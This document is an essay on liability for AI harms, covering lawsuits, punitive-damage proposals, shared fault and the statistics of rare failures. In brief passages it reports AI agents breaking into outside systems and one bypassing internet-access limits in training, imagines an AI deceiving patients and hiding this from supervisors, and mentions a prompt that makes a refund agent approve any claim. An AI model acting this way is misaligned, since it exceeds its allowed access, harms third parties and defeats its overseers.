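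On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit in New York, sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face hack, under the state's unfair competition law. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, and accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It is not asking for damages, but wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without permission, directly or through its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

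The complaint cites a recent California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own. LASST still has to prove the rest of its case, including that OpenAI's staff knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. Even if LASST wins, OpenAI will owe nothing for the July break-in, but it would risk penalties for a later one if it defied the court's order. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

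LASST's complaint also lists an attack on RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and attacks on Australian government websites. OpenAI apologised to Australia. When the victim is a public agency, taxpayers bear any clean-up costs the developer doesn't cover.

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations, in evaluations going back to April that it had misconfigured. Malicious code from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If CNBC is right about LASST's suit, none of the three had publicly sued Anthropic by the end of September. The breaches became public because Anthropic looked for them, and victims can't claim for an intrusion that nobody has traced.

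OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their practices before anyone sued. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These changes are the best evidence that companies respond to more than damages.

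It is hard to say what prompted the companies' August changes, but bad publicity and alarm inside the companies are likelier causes than government action. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach only in September, and on September 28 Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Both steps came too late to have caused the changes, although the companies may have expected something like them.

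Publicity also depends on someone disclosing the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably behind it. The first round of changes wasn't enough. In September, another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

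### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

None of these incidents came close to bankrupting a developer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to use cases of roughly this size to charge companies for catastrophes whose damages would exceed what they could pay. Courts would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When too few people volunteer, it deceives and coerces patients into taking part and hides this from its supervisors.

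Suppose 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm from an AI system, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would have the court award each patient $20 million in punitive damages to match it. A developer that expected such awards would have to account for the risk of catastrophe in its plans, even though no court could collect damages after a catastrophe happened.

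In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, which is $2 billion in the example. *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *CT* is all the compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. *EP* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, *EP* is 1. *EA* is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

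Because of the last fraction, more of the money goes to people whose injuries give the best warning of a catastrophe. Suppose the same system also causes $10 million of billing errors, and preventing those would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. *CT* doubles to $20 million, which halves each patient's share, but *EA* falls to 0.5, which restores it. The patients still receive $20 million each, and the victims of the billing errors receive no punitive damages. Without this fraction, a company could reduce the damages it owes by preventing billing errors while leaving the dangerous fault in place.

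American law does not currently allow such awards. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation, such as the multiple of 200 in the example. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* he says legislation is the more likely route. He was still presenting the proposal in February 2026, at an event listed by Harvard College (2026).

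The jury would also have to estimate *N*. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and experts could easily disagree by that much. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, if only implicitly, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. But the jury must judge the risk as it looked when the company deployed the system, and hindsight would mislead it in both directions. The failure shows that the system was more dangerous than it seemed, but also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, since the company will presumably withdraw it.

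Weil admits that the scheme works badly if catastrophes seldom give a warning first. If the developer in the example thinks there is only a 1 in 10 chance that a smaller accident will lead to a $2 billion award, it expects to pay $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected harm. A court could make up the difference by awarding $20 billion, which Weil's formula implies if *CT* is the harm expected in advance. But many start-ups couldn't pay that, so the judgment-proof problem returns.

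The scheme also works only if someone sues. Hugging Face declined to, though the prospect of a large punitive award might have changed its mind, and lawyers would certainly have been interested in taking the case.

Weil's second proposal is compulsory liability insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. A developer could deploy its system only if it found an insurer or raised enough capital to cover itself. The requirement brings in a more cautious decision-maker and makes the company pay from the first day. It helps most with start-ups, which could otherwise avoid paying most of a large judgment.

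However, an insurer whose policy pays at most $20 billion has no direct reason to charge for harm beyond that. For a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion loss, a fair premium would be $40 million, although the expected harm is $2 billion. The policy could still reduce the larger risk if the same precautions prevent both moderate and extreme accidents, as Trout expects to some extent. He has also suggested that the government could act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums for disasters that no private insurer can cover. Such a premium would work as a tax on risk. The company would pay it before a disaster, while courts and companies still existed, and the government could charge it without waiting for a smaller accident.

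Public anger and official inquiries cannot punish a company for a catastrophe that destroys both the company and the courts. They can reduce the risk only if smaller incidents provoke them beforehand, so, like punitive damages, they depend on warnings. For harms this large, van der Merwe and colleagues recommend safety rules that apply before deployment, possibly with licences for the most dangerous activities. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI safe, so regulators can require only existing precautions, while the threat of paying damages would push companies to find better ones. That is a good argument for liability where the company can pay. Where it can't, a regulator can refuse permission without having to collect damages afterwards, though it still needs an estimate of the risk.

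## Responsibility split among developers, deployers and users

Several companies often contribute to the same AI error, and each may expect to pay for so little of the harm that preventing it isn't worth the money. Liability may then deter none of them, even though most AI errors are far too small to bankrupt a company and many of the people harmed have a good legal claim.

### How each party's share shrinks

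Suppose a property company lets an AI agent run the heating in its buildings. One January night the agent turns off the heating in an empty flat to save energy. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins $400,000 of stock in the shop next door. The property company is the deployer. It subscribes to the agent through a software vendor, which built it on a developer's model. The property company's night technician, who was watching alerts from 60 buildings, had dismissed a warning about the flat.

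Contracts divide liability among the companies. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that software companies usually offer their products "as is" and disclaim all liability in terms that consumers have little or no power to negotiate. Business contracts often cap liability instead, commonly at a year's fees. In this example, the vendor owes the property company at most $20,000, and the developer has a similar cap in its contract with the vendor. A contract may also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses. The vendor might cover copyright claims, for example, while the property company covers claims arising from its use of the agent. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that vendors' caps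 push the remaining risk onto deployers and then onto consumers.

None of these clauses binds the shopkeeper, who signed nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract. But she has to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused the flood. She can support a claim against the property company with the dismissed warning and the decision to have one person watch 60 buildings. A claim against the vendor requires the agent's logs and an expert to interpret them. For a claim against the developer, she would have to link a choice made in training to one decision about one flat. The technician may have been careless too, but he could not pay a sum this large, and an employer normally pays for its employees' mistakes at work.

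The table uses invented figures and assumes that each company pays only for its own share of the fault.

| Party | Share of fault | Chance that the shopkeeper can make it pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property company | 50% | 50% | $100,000 |
| Software vendor | 30% | 25% | $30,000 |
| Model developer | 20% | 10% | $8,000 |
| Shopkeeper | none | | $262,000 |

Suppose separate thermostats, which turn the heating back on whatever the agent does, would cost $120,000 and prevent one such flood on average. They would prevent $400,000 of harm, yet none of the three companies would gain by buying them alone. Together the companies expect to pay $138,000 for such a flood, so all three could come out slightly ahead by splitting the cost of the thermostats. But they would have to negotiate the split, and each would prefer the others to pay.

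The liability rule and the caps can change these shares substantially. In some American states, the shopkeeper could collect the whole $400,000 from any one of the careless companies. If she collected it from the property company, the cap would let that company recover only $20,000 from the vendor. This partly fits the optimistic argument, because the property company chose to delegate the heating. But the vendor, which probably knows more about how the agent fails and could correct the fault for every customer at once, would have almost nothing at stake.

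### Many hands and the nearest human

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a similar difficulty in government the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official by his or her own contribution, rather than blame whoever was at the top or the organisation as a whole. A court that assigns percentages of fault attempts something similar, but it needs evidence of what each party did.

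An AI agent can contribute to harm, but nobody can sue it. *Operational Agency* gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can argue that its model is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. The article proposes that courts examine the agent's observable design, including its goals and safeguards, as evidence of what the people behind it intended or should have foreseen. This would help a court only if the victim could obtain the records.

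The person closest to a system is often the easiest to blame when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for blaming a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over in a situation they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on their errors.

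After Uber's self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but charged the operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Vasquez could have watched the road, but Uber had designed the job, which required one person to stay alert for hours while the car drove itself. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, so the company paid compensation while the operator took the criminal blame.

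In the heating example, the property company might dismiss the technician and tell customers it had dealt with the problem. That could protect its reputation with little effort without making the agent any safer. However, the human isn't always a scapegoat. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that an AI system invented, and those lawyers had full control over what they filed.

### Air Canada and Tesla

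In the simplest of the court cases, the deployer bore the whole cost. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to a chatbot on Air Canada's website, passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but according to another page, they couldn't claim it after travelling. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund. Over months of correspondence, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not pay the refund.

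In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but lost that argument because it hadn't submitted the relevant part of the contract. The tribunal ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in compensation plus interest and fees.

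In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal applied negligence without discussing how Air Canada had tested the chatbot. It found the airline careless largely because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. That comes close to holding a deployer responsible for whatever its chatbot tells customers. But Air Canada could still pay for only a tiny share of the harm from such errors. Moffatt spent about 15 months pursuing a few hundred dollars. If 100 passengers had received the same wrong answer and only one had persisted, the airline would have paid for roughly 1% of the harm.

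In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on the driver, George McGee, and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). In April 2019, McGee was driving his Tesla, which had Autopilot, when he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

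According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, compensation was $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Florida law generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million. McGee's share was about $86 million, far more than most drivers could pay. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that he had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing its total to $243 million.

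That total is about 1.9 times the full compensation. In the economic theory of punitive damages, an injurer that often escapes payment should pay proportionately more when a court holds it liable. A multiple of 1.9 would be about right if Tesla had to pay in a little over half of comparable crashes. Jalopnik describes the verdict as the first by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, and says that Tesla has since settled at least four other suits. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, so it probably expected to lose much less than it did.

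Tesla may end up paying less than the $243 million verdict, which the trial judge upheld in February 2026 (*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla says that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the total would fall to about $170 million. Tesla has also appealed, and on November 9 it was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict on the grounds that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The final amount is still uncertain more than seven years after the crash, and a manager deciding in 2019 how to describe or restrict Autopilot could easily have expected to be in another job by then.

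McGee stopped watching the road, and the jury assigned him most of the blame and Tesla a share. The plaintiffs argue on appeal that the evidence allowed the jury to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, as Curley reported in September. A developer that exaggerates a system's reliability leads users to underestimate how often it fails, so they delegate too much. Holding only users liable wouldn't remove the developer's incentive to exaggerate.

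### Workday and Google

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a vendor can be liable for decisions that its customers say are their own. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday rather than the employers in 2023 after 80 to 100 rejections, alleging that the company's screening tools discriminated against him. Judge Rita Lin ruled in 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer for the purposes of the case, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*.

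In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let claims under California's employment law go ahead even for people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. The law firm Duane Morris explains in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the plaintiffs had alleged that the screening and rejection decisions came from Workday's California operations.

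Workday is now trying to break up the group. In two filings on November 10, 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that the employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of the people who have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained from Workday contained no ages. A hearing on both filings is due on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

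Workday argues, among other things, that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features do no harm, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no answer. The test is whether the features change how often older, Black or disabled applicants are rejected. Still, the argument shows how hard it is for one applicant to prove what caused a rejection. If Lin refuses to let the applicants sue as a group, few will find it worthwhile to sue alone, and Workday's expected payments will fall even if some of the claims are sound.

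Google is both the developer and the deployer in a claim brought by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. Wolf River says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely claimed that the state's attorney general had sued it. Customers cancelled contracts, including one worth $150,000. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that Wolf River claims to have lost $24.7 million in 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court. He did not rule on whether Google was liable, and nobody has reported a ruling on that question since.

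When one company is both developer and deployer, there is no argument over which company is responsible, but victims still have to prove fault. In an earlier case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected the claim in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the answer and quickly found it was false, according to Bensinger's *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*. Wolf River can point to actual cancellations, which the legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks make its case considerably stronger. Plaintiffs can also try to show that the company knew about a falsehood and let it continue. James Keene, whose separate suit against Google survived in part in September 2026, alleges that AI Overviews kept repeating false claims about him long after he complained, according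 to Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026).

A Munich court took a simpler approach in June 2026, when it treated an AI Overview as Google's own content and held that a warning to check the answer did not protect the company, according to ASIS International. The summary had wrongly linked two publishers to scams, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. The court issued a temporary order to stop the false claims, but the order does not make Google pay the publishers for business they have already lost. Google said it would appeal.

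The Air Canada case is the only one in which the party that chose to delegate has clearly had to pay. The same would happen in Wolf River's case if Wolf River won. In the other two cases, the main target is the company that built the system, although employers or a driver decided how to use it. Making the builder pay can still affect the people who delegate, because the builder can raise its prices or restrict risky uses. But under a flat subscription, an employer pays the same whether it uses a ranking tool to sort 1,000 applications or to reject 100,000 without looking at them. The builder's liability would restrain delegation only if the builder charged more for riskier uses or refused to allow them.

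### What new laws would change

California's Assembly Bill 316, which LASST cites in its suit against OpenAI, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the software, a defence that Air Canada tried. It has been in force since January 2026. Utah passed a narrower rule in 2024 for violations of its consumer protection laws. Under the California law, a company can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame another company. In the heating example, the vendor could no longer claim that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that the property company should have had more than one technician on duty.

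Other laws offer companies protection from liability, known as a safe harbour, if they take precautions. Texas's AI governance law, also in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that discover a violation themselves, for instance through adversarial testing. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence protects companies from state penalties but not from victims' negligence claims. A broader safe harbour could protect them from those claims too. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts usually treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Under a broad safe harbour, compliance would be sufficient, so the amount of delegation would be as unrestrained as it is under negligence.

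The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, goes further for physical injury and damage to property. It treats software as a product, so a victim has to show that the software was defective but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or the causal link, the court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. The maker of the product and the maker of a defective component can each be liable for the whole loss, and no contract can take away the victim's rights. The directive's recitals name AI systems among the software it covers, although Ball writes that Europe's software liability rules do not apply to them. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

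These rules address several of the obstacles in the heating example, since both the vendor and the developer could owe the full amount. But the shopkeeper could not claim, because the directive does not cover property used exclusively for business, though a family next door with ruined furniture could. The directive also excludes discrimination and purely financial losses, such as an overpaid fare or a cancelled contract. Of the four main cases, only the Tesla crash involved the kind of harm it covers. The directive holds manufacturers liable, so a deployer is liable under it only after substantially modifying the product.

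In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, made courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. It would have applied to careless deployers as well as developers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Victims who blame a deployer's decision to delegate therefore still depend mainly on each country's fault rules.

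### The argument against broad strict liability

If victims struggle to prove fault, one solution is to make companies strictly liable for the harm their AI systems cause. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that this could leave the public worse off because many victims already have their own insurance. Suppose a delivery robot injures a pedestrian whose health insurance covers her hospital bill. Under strict liability, the robot company also buys insurance against that bill and adds the premium to its prices, so the public pays for two policies that cover the same injury. If the reduction in accidents were worth $3 a year to the average person but the extra insurance cost that person $5, they would be $2 worse off.

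This is a serious objection for injuries that health insurance covers, but the size of the duplication and the type of harm also matter. Health insurance would not have paid for Moffatt's fare, Wolf River's cancelled contracts or a job that an applicant never got. Where victims do have insurance, it compensates them without giving the injurer any reason to be careful. If the pedestrian's insurer pays and cannot recover the money from the robot company, the company pays none of that bill. Letting insurers recover the money would restore the incentive but add legal costs.

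Ball is more worried about innovation. He thinks software's freedom from most liability has helped the industry grow, and he expects courts to erode it for AI even if legislators do nothing. He suggests letting AI companies and their business customers divide foreseeable risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. A developer might offer a florist generous cover and a hospital much less. Companies that agreed to such contracts would get protection from tort claims. He does not think the contracts would be enough for catastrophes.

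This could work well between a developer and a business that understands what it is buying, but an injured stranger never agreed to the contract, as one reader objected in a comment on the essay. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for third parties. However, neither side has a commercial reason to pay for that once the law protects them from the stranger's claims, so legislators would have to require it and set the amount.

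American product liability is also less strict than it sounds. Ball notes that since 1998 influential guidance for judges has recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which resembles a negligence test. Most claims about AI errors would probably concern a system's design, so even if AI were classed as a product, victims might still have to show that a safer design was available. Presumptions like those in the EU directive would help more with proof, and would add less duplicated insurance than making companies pay for every accident. But if courts applied them only to negligence claims, a careful deployer would still have no financial reason to delegate less.

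## What a short record can show about rare failures

A deployer that paid for all the harm its system did would still delegate too much if it underestimated how often the system fails. The second premise of the optimistic argument is that deployers know this rate, at least roughly. They soon learn it when failures are common. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer once in 50 conversations, its deployer can find that out within a week by reading a sample. But a system that fails once in 100,000 tasks can run for months without a failure, and so can one that fails once in a million.

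### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a rate *p* and each task is an independent trial, like a roll of the same die. The chance that it completes one task without failing is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it completes *n* tasks without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the *p* that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

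(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *n* × *p* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three: after *n* independent tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

After 20,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 6,700. In the earlier example, where delegating a task saves $2 and a failure does $1 million of harm, delegation pays only if the failure rate is below 1 in 500,000. The bound is about 75 times that threshold. The system may be much more reliable than the bound, and it may never fail, but good and bad systems usually produce the same record.

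| True failure rate | Expected harm per task | Chance of 20,000 clean tasks | Chance of 1.5 million clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6,700 | $150 | 5% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | 82% | less than 1 in a million |
| 1 in 500,000 | $2 | 96% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | 98% | 22% |

A system that fails on average once in 100,000 tasks causes $10 of expected harm for every $2 it saves. Yet if 100 firms each ran it for 20,000 tasks, about 82 of them would see no failures.

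Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 500,000 takes 1.5 million tasks without a failure, or just over four years at 1,000 tasks a day. A deployer with the worse system would usually find out sooner, but from a $1 million failure, unless it had kept the stakes small in the meantime. Even a system that fails once in a million tasks, and so is twice as reliable as it needs to be, would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. After a single failure, the deployer would need about 2.4 million tasks in total to reach the same bound.

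### How many miles would be enough

The classic statement of this problem is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, on how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula above, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

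More demanding comparisons require many more miles. Estimating a fatality rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, a study would need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before selling them to the public.

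Waymo has since driven about the distance in their best-known figure. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's safety data page. The table compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes, and the intervals leave out any uncertainty in the human rate.

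| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The interval for serious crashes is wider because it depends on only three events. Even so, its lower end is a very large improvement.

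Deaths are much harder to judge. The figures available for Waymo in January 2026 covered about 127 million miles and two fatal crashes. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reported that Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the crashes and got one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the American average of one per 80 million. But a reader commenting in the magazine The Argument pointed out that the 95% interval for two events runs from one death per 17.5 million miles to one per 529 million. Waymo's cars could have been anywhere from more than four times as deadly as the average driver to more than six times as safe.

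A third fatal crash followed in Dallas in August. Three deaths in more than 271 million miles is fewer than one per 90 million, so the same calculation now favors Waymo. Neither result is strong evidence. With three deaths, Waymo would need about 710 million miles to reach the bound that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths.

The division is also unfair to Waymo in one respect. Slotkin reports in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that one of the deaths happened when a person driving at about 98 mph set off a seven-car crash that also hit an empty Waymo. National statistics spread that death over the miles of all seven cars, while Raifman's method counts all of it against Waymo. Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of the three fatal crashes.

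### The dispute over Waymo's record

Waymo wrote in September 2026 that its data was "unequivocal". Several researchers Zipper interviewed were unconvinced, and the small number of deaths was not their only reason.

Henry Liu, who runs a vehicle-testing center at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo had mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Comparing those miles with ordinary human driving would be misleading. Waymo's benchmark answers much of this objection because it leaves out freeways, comes from the same counties and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. But it can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas has much snow.

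Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that Waymo's cars in California are empty for about half their miles, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82% as injury crashes. Another complaint is that remote staff help the cars out of difficulty. This means the crash counts measure the cars and the staff together, but it doesn't make the counts wrong.

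Liu also wanted an unbiased analysis. Waymo employees have co-written most of the research, although they use federally required crash reports and publish the data for others to check. The results have also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles that found an 80% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as today's figure.

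The evidence on injuries is therefore strong for the streets where Waymo operates. Raifman himself said in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) that autonomous vehicles are "likely quite safer than human drivers for most driving conditions", as long as they stay where companies now allow them to drive. The two sides largely agree that the record is still too short to judge deaths. Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, accepts that the company has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

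### Why 20,000 tasks may count for fewer

Few deployers have anything like Waymo's data, and the rule of three overstates what their data shows because it assumes that the deployer notices every failure. Nobody checks every delegated result, so a "clean" record is one in which no failure was noticed. If the deployer notices only one failure in ten, 20,000 apparently clean tasks support an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 670 rather than 1 in 6,700.

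The rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Developers update their models often, and an update can introduce failures that the old version never had. Koopman wants robotaxi companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo instead pools the miles of all its software versions, because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. Pooling is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last, but the data are partly meant to test that assumption.

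Waymo could restart its mile count and still have enough data for some purposes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it added about 100 million in the next six months. Human drivers would have had nearly 400 injury crashes over that distance, which is plenty for a comparison, but only about one fatal crash. A firm that has run 20,000 tasks and receives a new model does not have that much data to fall back on.

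A software update needs a new track record, even when it is meant to fix a known fault. Late in 2025 Waymo changed its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Federal investigators are now examining whether the change worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

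New tasks cause a similar problem. Waymo began driving on freeways in 2025, and its safety comparison doesn't cover them. In May 2026 it suspended the service to look into how its cars handled construction sites, and in June it recalled the software on all its vehicles because several had entered closed sections of highway. After it resumed, three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that in November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways and barred them. More than 270 million miles of driving on city streets had provided little evidence of this fault. For an office agent, the equivalent of freeway driving might be a larger payment, a different language or access to another database.

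Attackers undermine the calculation more thoroughly, because they choose the tasks. Suppose a refund agent handles 20,000 requests from honest customers without a mistake. Then a fraudster finds a wording that makes it approve any claim, and posts it online. The failure rate now depends on how many people use the trick, and no number of honest requests can put a limit on that.

Failures can also share a cause, so tasks are not independent. In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Slotkin reports that Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark intersections, but that some asked remote staff for confirmation, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and many cars stopped in the road. On ordinary days, someone had been free to answer each request.

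Suppose a deployer completes its 20,000 tasks in 20 days, and the failure it fears depends on something that affects a whole day, such as an outage or a faulty data feed. For that failure, it has run only 20 trials. By the same method, it can conclude only that fewer than about 14% of days are bad. On a bad day, many of that day's roughly 1,000 tasks may fail together.

### How people read a clean record

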